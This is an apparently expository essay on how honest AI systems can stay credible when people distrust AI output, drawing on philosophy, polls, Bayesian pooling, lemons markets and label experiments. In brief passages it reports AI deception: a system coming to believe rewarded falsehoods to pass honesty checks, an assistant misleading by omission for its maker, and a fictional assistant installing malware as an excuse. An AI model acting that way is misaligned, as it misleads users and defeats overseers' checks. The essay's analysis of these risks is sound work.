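# How honest AI systems can remain credible when people distrust AI output

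## Honesty, credibility and warranted trust

An AI system's credibility is how believable people think it is, which can differ from how much belief it deserves. Some chatbots invent facts, and some serve the interests of the companies that run them. People who know this may doubt every machine-written answer, including those from a system that makes only well-supported claims. Philosophers of testimony, psychologists of persuasion, economists and cryptographers can all help answer how such a system could earn belief without people also believing systems that mislead them.

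Suppose a woman who takes simvastatin for her cholesterol gets a prescription for the antibiotic clarithromycin and asks a chatbot whether she can take the two together. The chatbot says she should not, because the antibiotic blocks the enzyme that clears the statin, so the statin builds up in the blood and can damage muscle. It advises her to call her pharmacist before the next dose. The chatbot's explanation and advice are correct, but she has heard that AI makes things up, so she ignores the answer and takes both pills.

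She applied a *discount*, meaning she gave a statement less weight because of its source. A *blanket discount* is the same discount applied to all AI output, honest or not. Her response was understandable because she had no way of telling this chatbot from one that invents drug interactions.

### Terms that are easy to run together

An *honest system* is an AI system that asserts only what it has good reason to believe and does not try to mislead. *Accuracy* is the share of a system's statements that are true, regardless of its intent.

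Honest systems can be inaccurate. Suppose a chatbot gives the dose in the current national guideline, and two years later the guideline committee withdraws that dose because the trial behind it was flawed. The chatbot's statement was false, but it had good grounds for making it. Accurate systems can also be dishonest. A drug company's assistant might answer questions about blood pressure only with true statements about the company's own pill, and never mention the generic that works as well at a tenth of the price. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the omission.

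*Trustworthiness* is how far a source deserves belief on a given kind of question. A chatbot may deserve belief about drug interactions but very little about tomorrow's bus times. *Credibility* is how believable the listener finds the source. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites earlier findings that users may treat fluent, confident prose as a sign of credibility even when the fluency has no connection with accuracy. A fluent chatbot that invents court cases can therefore be highly credible but untrustworthy. The chatbot in the statin case had the opposite problem.

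*Warranted trust* is trust that rests on evidence of trustworthiness and would fall if the trustworthiness fell. Suppose two lawyers accept the same correct AI summary of a ruling, one after comparing it with the ruling and the other because the layout looked good. Karnatak and colleagues criticise much research on "appropriate reliance" for considering only whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. By that standard, both lawyers did equally well. But if the company switched to a worse model and kept the same layout, the first lawyer would notice the first bad summary when checking it against the ruling, while the second would keep trusting the summaries because the layout hadn't changed.

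Warranted trust therefore depends on the listener as well as the speaker. Karnatak and colleagues borrow the philosopher Edward Craig's idea of a good informant, who is competent and also carries a detectable sign of competence that an inquirer can use to decide whether to rely on them. They treat this sign as part of trustworthiness itself, which they see as a property of the relation between a user and a system. On their account, a system that gives users no means of inspecting and contesting its answers is not epistemically trustworthy, however often it is right. It seems more useful to separate trustworthiness from the sign of it, because we can then say that in the statin case the source deserved belief but the listener had no way to tell that it did.

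### A standard for the speaker

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines two properties that people might require of AI systems. A system is *honest* if it says only what it believes, and *truthful* if it says only what is true. To test for honesty, an evaluator has to compare the system's statements with its beliefs, and it is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something. To test for truthfulness, the evaluator compares the statements with the world.

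They also find a loophole in honesty. If falsehoods bring reward, a system under an honesty rule has an incentive to come to believe the falsehoods, after which it passes every honesty check. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. (The definition of an honest system given above is stricter than theirs here: it asks for good grounds as well as sincerity, and a self-deluded system has none.)

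*Truthful AI* proposes holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. Since no system can be perfectly truthful, the standard is to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, meaning statements that AI systems of the day ought to have recognised as too likely to be false. The standard can therefore become stricter as systems improve. The paper's example of a falsehood from 2021 is GPT-3, an early large language model, repeating the superstition that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The same statement from a current system would be much easier to call negligent. The paper also considers a standard against *damaging* falsehoods, but rejects it because someone would have to trace the effects of each statement long after the system made it. Adjudicators would apply the chosen standard to particular statements when someone challenged them, and certifiers would assess whether whole systems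 are robustly truthful.

Evans and colleagues observe that where people cannot tell true statements from false ones, "disbelieving falsehoods will also mean disbelieving truths". Part of the appeal of a standard that people could rely on is that it would let them reject falsehoods without also rejecting truths.

A serious objection to certifying AI systems as truthful is that certifiers have no direct access to the truth. They can report only that a system rarely says anything their procedure catches as egregiously false, so calling it "truthful" claims more than anyone has tested. Once the certificate is valuable, developers will train for it. A system under pressure to persuade could then avoid the kind of falsehood that evaluators catch and mislead by other means, such as an omission, a well-chosen anecdote, or a true remark that leads the listener to a false conclusion. The drug company's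 assistant would pass, and it might do more harm than before if the certificate made people less wary of it.

Evans and colleagues partly accept this objection. They acknowledge that every mechanism for judging truth will make errors, they worry about political capture of the judges, and they leave room for later standards that also cover honesty, motive and harm. The objection seems right about how much a certificate can claim, but a certificate could still be useful. Invented drug interactions are egregious falsehoods, and they are what the woman with the statin feared. A certificate that reported only how rarely a system produces them would have given her a reason to take the warning seriously, though it would give nobody a reason to trust the drug company's choice of facts.

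### What listeners respond to

Psychologists were studying how people respond to sources they trust or distrust long before chatbots existed. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, at Yale, gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. For an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, some students read that it came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Students moved further towards an article's view when they thought well of its source, but both groups learned the facts equally well. Four weeks later the better source's advantage had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source.

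So people can take in a message even when they discount it. Discounting affects whether they accept the message, and that effect can fade whether the message is true or false.

The research that grew out of this work divides credibility into two components. *Expertise* is whether the source seems to know the subject. *Perceived honesty*, which researchers usually call "trustworthiness" in a narrower sense of the word, is whether the source seems willing to tell what it knows. People can doubt an AI system on either count, and "AI makes things up" could express either doubt. A good result on a pharmacology exam should help reassure someone who doubts that the system knows pharmacology, but it doesn't address the concern that the system is steering them towards a sponsor's product.

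### Trust, or only reliance?

Some philosophers would say that "trust" is the wrong word for how people depend on AI. In a 1986 essay, Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance, arguing that trust counts on the other party's goodwill. Someone who relies on a shelf is disappointed if it gives way, but someone whose friend gives away a secret is betrayed. On this view, a chatbot has no goodwill and cannot betray anyone, so people can rely on it, wisely or unwisely, but those who say they trust it are mistaken about what it is. Talk of trusting the machine can also draw attention away from the people who built it and who could properly be blamed.

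Simion and Kelp, as Karnatak and colleagues summarise them, ground an AI system's trustworthiness in its function. The function gives the system obligations, and the system is trustworthy if it is strongly enough disposed to fulfil them, whether or not it has goodwill. Karnatak and colleagues themselves stay neutral about the system's inner life and ask only whether its outputs work as a trustworthy source's would, for instance by signalling uncertainty where there is some.

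This dispute matters little for warranted trust as defined above, because we can ask whether reliance, like trust, rests on evidence and would fall if the source got worse. But the reliance view draws attention to the chatbot's maker, whom the comparison with shelves leaves out. Unlike a shelf's owner, the maker may have an interest in what people conclude from the product. It may profit from a slanted answer and can retrain the chatbot next week, so evidence about the chatbot's past behaviour covers only part of what a listener needs to know.

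### When to defer and when to withhold

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when it is rational to take an AI system's word over human judgment, including one's own. Lange starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of *epistemic authority*. A source is an authority for someone on a subject if it is much better placed than they are, it can and will help them towards the truth, and they correctly believe both of these things. The chatbot in the statin case, however good it was, therefore could not be an authority for a woman who did not believe it was any good.

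One view, *preemptionism*, holds that if a system does qualify, its output should replace the user's own reasons altogether. The argument is that if a source has a better track record than you, combining your judgment with its verdict will tend to make the result less accurate. Lange thinks this view goes wrong for human experts and is worse for AI. A successful but opaque system can come to look infallible, so that users assume it has already considered whatever they know. It may also show none of the hesitation or confusion that reveals when a human expert is failing. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict has no basis for reasoning further about the case.

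Lange's alternative is a *total evidence* view, on which the output counts as one weighty reason among the user's others. The user defers by default, and withholds or revisits that deference if any of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors in the system;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
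- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

All this applies to systems that have demonstrated their reliability. Lange holds that distrust of a system that has not, perhaps because its training data are opaque or its record is poor, is rational and not mere prejudice against new technology. Lange judges that few current systems meet this standard. The closest are narrow tools such as medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation, stay within a well-defined domain, and let clinicians question odd results.

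The woman with the statin has evidence that AI systems in general make things up, but Lange's second condition concerns errors in the particular system. Still, if she cannot tell this chatbot from the others, the record of the whole group is her best evidence about any one of them. It was therefore reasonable for her not to defer to the chatbot, but unreasonable to ignore its answer, because a warning from a source of unknown quality is still some evidence and a call to the pharmacist takes five minutes.

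The same distinction helps interpret Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 US adults. The pollsters asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81 percent preferred a combination of the two, 14 percent wanted the human alone and 3 percent the AI alone. A computer scientist at the university took the 81 percent as a sign of distrust. On a total evidence view, most of that group may want a second reader to catch what the first one missed, which is sensible if the two make different mistakes. The 14 percent more clearly discount the AI's reading, since they would give up the more accurate reader entirely.

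### Use and distrust in 2026

People use AI a great deal, and many of them say they do not trust it. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 51 percent had used AI to research a topic, up from 37 percent a year earlier. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans had used AI and that 58 percent trusted it not much or not at all. A second YouGov poll (2026), at the start of April, asked more narrowly about trust in AI to provide accurate information, and opinion split almost evenly. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults in July and August, only 20 percent said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

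| US poll, 2026 | What the pollsters asked about | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February | Trust in AI | 35% a fair amount or more | 58% not much or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University, March | How often one can trust information from AI | 21% most or almost all of the time | 76% only some of the time or hardly ever |
| YouGov, March–April | Trust in AI to provide accurate information | 47% a great deal or a fair amount | 45% not much or not at all |
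| AP-NORC, July–August | Confidence that information from AI is reliable and factual | 9% extremely or very | 49% not very or not at all |

The share of favourable answers ranges from 9 to 47 percent within one country and one year. Much of that range must come from the wording of the questions and the answer options offered, so no single figure should be treated as the level of trust in AI.

The people who use AI and the people who distrust it are to some extent different, but the two groups must overlap heavily. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries. Its lead author summarizes the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), which reports that 75 percent of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Across the six countries with earlier data, 51 percent of respondents now use standalone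 AI systems weekly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76 percent trusted AI information only some of the time or hardly ever, while 27 percent volunteered that they had never used AI tools. Even if all the non-users are among that 76 percent, about half of all adults still seem to have used AI and doubt much of what it tells them.

In Simon's figures, 64 percent of respondents chose faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, and 21 percent said they get more reliable information from AI than from other sources. People will evidently use a source they doubt if it is quick enough, so heavy use is poor evidence that a system's makers have solved the problem of credibility.

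Distrust of AI companies is at least as widespread. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) cites a CNN poll from June in which 69 percent of Americans trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, 46 percent said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers on the platform influenced its answers. Better scores on knowledge tests would not remove this doubt, because it is about honesty.

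American figures probably overstate how much the world distrusts AI. Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous about it. Distrust is also not limited to AI. The University of Oxford reports that trust in news has dropped to 37 percent across 48 markets, the lowest since its Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that participants in its 2025 survey rounds had more confidence in AI chatbots than in their elected representatives.

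Polls of this kind also can't show whether someone who tells Quinnipiac that they trust AI "only some of the time" discounts everything a chatbot produces or, ideally, believes what is true and doubts what is false. To find out, researchers have to observe how people respond to particular true and false statements, as experiments with AI labels do.

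## The argument that general distrust silences honest systems

Someone who doubts everything AI produces may be right about most systems and wrong about the one she is using. The argument that such doubt silences honest systems has four premises:

1. Listeners cannot tell honest systems from dishonest ones.
2. They therefore give each system's statements the weight that an average system's statements deserve.
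3. Honest systems therefore have less influence than they should.
4. Honesty then stops paying, so developers put less effort into it and the average gets worse.

Economists call it *pooling* when listeners can't tell honest sources from dishonest ones, and *separation* when they can. If all four premises hold, pooling leads to a downward spiral, because as the average output gets worse, people become more distrustful and honesty is rewarded even less.

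### What pooling costs a true statement

Suppose that 40 percent of AI systems are honest and answer 95 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. The other 60 percent do no better than a coin flip. A listener who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false asks one of these systems whether the claim is true, without knowing which kind of system it is. The system answers yes.

If she knew the system was honest, she should now be 95 percent confident in the claim. Since she doesn't know, she has to average over both kinds of system:

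0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68

She should therefore be 68 percent confident, even if the system she happens to be using is one of the honest ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, extends this to claims that did not start out fifty-fifty. The listener multiplies her odds that the claim is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the answer is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 for a system she knows to be honest and 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1, for an unknown member of the pool.

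| Share of systems that are honest | Confidence a "yes" warrants, from an even start | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 19 |
| 80% | 86% | 6.1 |
| 60% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 40% | 68% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 59% | 1.4 |

The first few bad systems cause most of the fall in the likelihood ratio. When only one system in five answers at random, the ratio has already fallen by two thirds. Random answers are also a mild assumption, since a system that misleads on purpose can be wrong more often than chance. If the dishonest 60 percent were right only 30 percent of the time, a yes would warrant 56 percent confidence.

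How much influence an honest system loses depends on what the listener has to decide. Suppose an importer asks whether a tariff exemption covers her goods. She would pay a $3,000 penalty for claiming it wrongly and overpay by $1,000 if she missed a valid exemption, so she should claim it only if she is more than 75 percent confident that it applies. A yes from a system she knew to be honest would be enough. If distrust leaves her only 68 percent confident after hearing yes, she should not claim the exemption, which is what she would have done without asking.

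By contrast, suppose the woman with the statin thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance her two drugs were dangerous together. A warning from a system she knew to be honest should raise that to 83 percent. A warning from an unknown system should raise it to only 35 percent, but that is still plenty to justify calling her pharmacist. Pooling therefore silences honest systems mainly when acting on a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

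### Do people judge one AI by the others?

There is some evidence that one AI system's misconduct lowers people's opinion of others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had about 700 Americans read about an office assistant, described either as a chatbot or as a human. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, the assistant did nothing wrong. Readers of the first version thought worse of chatbot assistants in general if the assistant was a chatbot, and of human assistants in general if the assistant was human. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

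In a second experiment, the assistant had a name, and participants rated "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". The AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but the human's misconduct did not affect their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are.

These ratings were about morality, and a system can behave badly without getting its facts wrong. But Longoni and colleagues studied errors in government welfare programmes in 13 experiments, and found that an AI's wrong decision lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's wrong decision lowered their opinion of other humans. All these experiments used written scenarios about unfamiliar systems, whereas someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year can also draw on that experience.

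If people judged each system by the average, their reliance should follow the average closely. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small market of AI systems. In tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten systems. Some of the ten were poor, and the researchers varied how many. When participants had no information about individual systems, they responded to the number of poor ones, but too weakly. They delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only a little over ten rounds.

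So the average affects how much people rely on AI, but the Bayesian calculation doesn't predict the amount correctly. When most systems on the market are good, honest ones lose more influence than that mix justifies, and dishonest ones keep influence they don't deserve when most are bad.

Erlei and colleagues also ran a version with many poor systems in which participants could see each system's quality in full. Participants avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and lost about 20 percent of what they could have earned by always delegating. Pooling cannot explain this reluctance, because participants could tell the good systems from the poor ones. Some people may dislike the risk or prefer to decide for themselves. A system that proved its honesty beyond doubt might still meet some of the same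 reluctance.

### A higher bar for belief

The listener in the Bayesian example judged statements only by their source, but real listeners can also consider a statement's content. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combines experiments from 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. Any such ability weakens the first premise, because a listener who can spot falsehoods has some way to tell a system that spreads them from one that doesn't.

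Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates this ability from a person's general willingness to believe. For example, a listener might find each statement more or less plausible and accept those above some threshold. True statements tend to seem more plausible than false ones, but the two groups overlap. Her *sensitivity* is the distance between the average plausibility of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. A blanket discount raises her threshold without changing her sensitivity.

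Take a listener whose sensitivity is 1 and whose threshold is halfway between the two averages. If plausibility follows a bell curve in each group, she accepts 69 percent of true statements and 31 percent of false ones. Then she hears that AI makes things up, and raises her threshold by one standard deviation. She now accepts 31 percent of true statements and 7 percent of false ones. *Discernment*, the difference between the two acceptance rates, has fallen from 38 points to 24. She believes fewer falsehoods, but only because she believes less of everything. (Discernment can rise when the threshold does, if the listener was too credulous to start with. Her sensitivity would still be the same.)

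Pfänder and Altay found that people erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Ratings of true news fell short of full belief by 0.32 standard deviations more than ratings of false news fell short of full disbelief. They conclude that there is more room to get people to accept true news than to get them to reject false news.

This result depends on which news people see. Most of the experiments used false stories that fact-checkers had picked out, which may be easier to recognise than ordinary falsehoods. In three papers that sampled fresh headlines automatically, people were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people are too sceptical of whatever a chatbot tells them.

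Warnings about AI seem to increase doubt without making people better at telling true news from false. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a third watched no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were genuine, and four were AI-generated and false.

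People who had seen the disinformation video called more items fake than those who had seen no video. The odds ratio was 1.16, so someone who would otherwise call half the items fake would now call about 54 percent fake. The researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to false items. Average sensitivity was 0.14 in this group and 0.12 in the group without a video, both close to zero, the score for pure guessing. Many viewers of the disinformation video wrote that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore".

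The evidence for a shift in the threshold is weaker than the evidence that sensitivity did not improve. When Tulin and colleagues calculated each person's bias with signal detection methods, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. They also used a pretest to avoid items that were too easy or too hard, so the very low sensitivity partly reflects their choice of items. Still, the low sensitivity shows that the ability Pfänder and Altay found can almost disappear with some AI-made material, and in those cases the first premise looks close to true.

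### When distrust is the right response

A high threshold makes sense when most of what a listener hears is false. The listener described above makes 31 errors per 100 statements with her original threshold, regardless of how many are true. If 90 of the 100 are true, raising the threshold increases her errors to 63, nearly all of which are true statements she rejects. If only 10 are true, the same change cuts her errors to 13. The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, since believing a false investment tip may do far more harm than missing a good one.

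One person's distrust also affects other people, because people learn from each other's reactions. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that attaches an AI verdict of "true" or "false" to a news story. Users judge the story one after another. Each has a private impression of the story, with a fixed chance of being right, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the AI verdict and the judgments of earlier users. Users can't see the private impressions behind those earlier judgments.

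If users think the AI is at least as accurate as their own impressions, the first user sides with the AI whatever her impression was. The second user can't learn anything about that impression from her judgment, so he is in the same position and also sides with the AI. Economists call this an *information cascade*. A thousand people can agree with the AI this way without adding any evidence for its verdict, even though they seem to have confirmed it independently.

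If users think the AI is less accurate than they are, the first users rely on their own impressions. A cascade still forms eventually, but these early judgments can first overturn the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

In one simulation, users' private impressions were right 70 percent of the time and the AI was right 55 percent of the time. Users who overrated the AI and followed it were right 55 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for users who treated its verdict as weak evidence. Lu and colleagues conclude that trusting a weak AI too much is worse than having no AI, while trusting a strong one too little only wastes its information. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, a crowd like this one should follow the AI only when its verdicts are right more than about 84.5 percent of the time. The threshold is higher if believing a false story is the more harmful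 error.

Distrust can still waste much of an honest system's value. By the same formulas, a crowd that treats a 95-percent-accurate AI as weak evidence ends up right 87 percent of the time, making about two and a half times as many errors as it would by following the AI.

But the crowd may not know which kind of AI it has. Suppose the verdict comes from a random member of the pool described earlier, in which 40 percent of systems are honest and the average accuracy is 68 percent. A crowd that always follows the verdict will be right 68 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for a crowd that treats it as weak evidence. So as long as people cannot tell the systems apart, the crowd does better to distrust the verdict, even though this wastes information from the honest systems.

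That conclusion depends on people being fairly good judges themselves. Lu and colleagues compared their model with data from an earlier experiment, in which groups of 11 people judged news stories in turn. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5 percent. With impressions that poor, the model's break-even accuracy drops to about 53 percent, so the groups should have followed the AI. But when people formed an impression before seeing the AI's verdict, they gave the verdict, on average, about half as much weight as their impression. About a fifth of participants gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impressions.

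The model is a simplification in which every story is either true or false and users form their impressions independently, whereas real people often share the same misconceptions. The comparison with human behaviour also rests on a single experiment. The difference between the two kinds of mistake seems more reliable than the exact percentages, because it comes from everyone seeing the same verdict, which happens on many platforms.

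### Why honesty might stop paying

The claim that pooling makes the pool worse comes from the economics of used cars. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a market in which sellers know whether their cars are good or bad ("lemons" in American slang), but buyers do not. Good and bad cars must therefore sell for the same price, which is less than a good car is worth. Owners of good cars keep them, the average quality of the cars for sale drops, and buyers offer less.

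Akerlof shows that this can destroy a market. In a version of his example with dollar figures, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the cars still on offer are worth an average of only about $560 to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers than the price, so no car is sold.

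Dishonesty therefore prevents honest trades as well as losing cheated buyers their money. With AI, it would lead people to ignore correct warnings and keep developers from building good systems.

Akerlof also explains why individual sellers have little reason to improve. When buyers judge by a group average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group. Suppose a developer with 1 percent of the AI market improves its system from being right 50 percent of the time to 95 percent. The market's average accuracy rises by less than half a percentage point. Competitors get nearly all of the resulting trust, although the developer paid for all of the work.

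AI systems differ from used cars in that users can check some of their answers almost at once, for example by running computer code. Developers therefore have a reason to make systems more capable even if nobody believes what those systems say about medicine, and some of that improvement should carry over to medicine. It is less clear that honesty would carry over, since a system can write working code and still slant its answers about its owner's products.

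Some AI answers are harder to check than a used car. A buyer usually learns within months whether a car is a lemon, but someone who heeds an AI's warning not to combine two drugs may never learn whether the combination would have harmed her. Such answers are what economists call *credence goods*, products that customers cannot judge even after using them. The usual examples are car repairs and medical treatment.

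*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) compares human credence goods markets with markets in which language models act as both experts and customers. When each customer dealt with an expert only once, the AI markets worked only if experts were liable for fraud. Without liability, the human markets did much better than the AI markets. Most human customers trusted the experts enough to approach them, and the experts cheated fairly rarely. So a market can survive even when dishonesty is profitable and hard to detect, but that seems to depend on dispositions that the AI agents in these experiments did not share.

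The British magazine Prospect reports a result that suggests the pool of AI systems did get worse for a time. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that chatbots gave false answers to 35 percent of its questions about the news, roughly double the rate a year before. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to chatbots being built to answer even when they are unsure.

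If every answer that was neither false nor a refusal was correct, the share of correct answers also rose, from about half to about two thirds. That made the product better for users who wanted as many right answers as possible, but worse for those who needed to rely on each answer. Because an honest system would sometimes decline to answer, the change looks like the market failing to reward honesty, but it may reflect what users asked for more than any downward spiral. The chatbots are also no longer current.

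### A newspaper that gained from distrust

If distrust made honesty unprofitable, a reputable source should lose customers when people learn how easily AI can fool them. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that found the opposite. The researchers worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper, which employs one of them. A fuller account, presented under the same title in July 2026 (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), describes 17,199 people who took a short online quiz in February and March 2025, about 94 percent of whom were subscribers.

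Half of the readers had to say which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated, and got 28 percent right. The other half had to say which countries similar pictures came from, and got 88 percent right. The AI quiz increased readers' worry about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in every news outlet and social media platform they were asked about, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Trust in the newspaper fell by only about 0.05 standard deviations, from an average of 2.9 on a scale that ended at 3.

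Yet these readers used the newspaper more. The researchers could follow about 6,000 of them on its website. In the first few days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version made 2.5 percent more daily visits than the others. Five months later, the share still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled.

To explain this, Campante and colleagues propose a model in which readers want accurate information and AI fakes make every outlet less reliable. An outlet that can limit the damage, for example by checking pictures before it prints them, becomes less reliable than it was but more reliable relative to its rivals. Readers can then use it more even though they trust it less. On this account, the fourth premise depends on how far a source's credibility falls compared with the alternatives. A general loss of trust can increase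 the reward for honesty, provided people already know who is honest.

This result is tentative. The increase in visits was hard to distinguish from zero after the first five days, and the quiz did not change how much readers said they would pay for news. A February 2026 survey of different readers found no effect of the same kind of quiz on worry or trust. The newspaper also delivered the warning itself, which showed readers that it could tell real pictures from fake ones, and some may have stayed because the quiz impressed them. The same team has since registered a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), but the registry entry gives no results.

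The result probably does not carry over to a new AI system. The extra visits came from people who already visited the newspaper more than 11 times a day, while light readers did not change their habits. A new system has no heavy users, so its prospective users are more like the light readers. The warning is also about AI, so someone who has just failed to recognise AI-generated pictures has a reason to turn to a newspaper with human reporters, but no obvious reason to turn to an unfamiliar AI system.

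People who lose trust in the usual sources may not look for a more reliable one. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which people who had grown sceptical of mainstream news turned to alternative outlets.

An AI system that has been widely used for years might keep its regular users through a scare about AI, much as the newspaper did. Distrust would then help the systems people already know at the expense of newcomers. This outcome differs from Akerlof's collapsing market, but it may be just as bad for an honest newcomer. It would also do little to reward honesty among the established systems, unless users had originally chosen them for their honesty.

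## How far people do discount what AI says

The silencing argument depends on the assumption that people give a statement less weight when they know it comes from AI. Researchers test this in two ways. Some ask people how accurate or trustworthy a message seems, which measures its credibility. Others compare what people believe with and without the message, or before and after it, which measures its influence. Researchers often use credibility as a stand-in for influence, but the two can differ. A reader who learns that AI wrote an article on rent control might rate its credibility 3.8 out of 5 instead of 4, yet change her mind about rent control just as much.

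The argument holds only if distrust makes people less influenced by what AI says. If the woman with the statin had rated her chatbot's warning poorly but still called her pharmacist, the warning would have worked.

### Small penalties in ratings

Most of the research on ratings concerns news. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, combined 30 experiments and found that people consider news slightly less credible when they think a machine wrote it. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) combined 31 studies in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* and also found a small drop in credibility for both the article and its source.

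The two reviews differ on when an AI label does the most harm. In Wang and Huang's review, the label lowered readers' evaluations of an article more when a machine had actually written it. In the review by Kim and colleagues, the label lowered credibility more when a human had written the article. Evaluations and credibility are different measures, so both findings could be right, but neither seems safe to generalise.

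*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments in which nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK saw headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half the stories were true and half false, and each had one headline written by a human and one by ChatGPT. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered people's ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines. It also lowered ratings just as much when the researchers deliberately put it on human-written headlines.

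This blanket discount is small. People rated unlabelled true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale, while the label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI-written headlines by only 0.21 points. A true headline with the label should therefore still look far more accurate than a false one without it. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

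In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label had no significant effect when participants read that AI had only polished a journalist's article, or that it had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The penalty appeared when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and it was about the same when they got no explanation. People apparently take the bare label to mean that no human was involved. A news organisation can correct that impression, but the impression is usually accurate for a chatbot's answers.

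*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample. In mid-2024, the researchers showed 3,861 British adults, from a panel recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 4.1 percent of the scale and readers' interest in the policy by 3.2 percent, but did not affect their support for the policy. That last result is weak evidence about influence because the researchers measured support only after everyone had read the article, so we can't tell whether the article changed anyone's mind even without the note.

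The penalty was much smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the penalty comes from unfamiliarity, in which case it should shrink as people get used to AI. That would also help dishonest systems. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a review of experiments on AI-generated misinformation with 33,801 participants, in which the more recent studies reported higher credibility for false AI-written text.

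### Penalties where human and AI texts mix

The penalty is also larger when people think they are seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they believed AI wrote the hosts' profiles, but only when they thought they were seeing both AI-written and human-written profiles. The researchers call this the Replicant Effect. Altay and Gilardi cite a similar result from Longoni and colleagues, who found that an AI label on headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when each participant saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when participants saw both AI and human labels.

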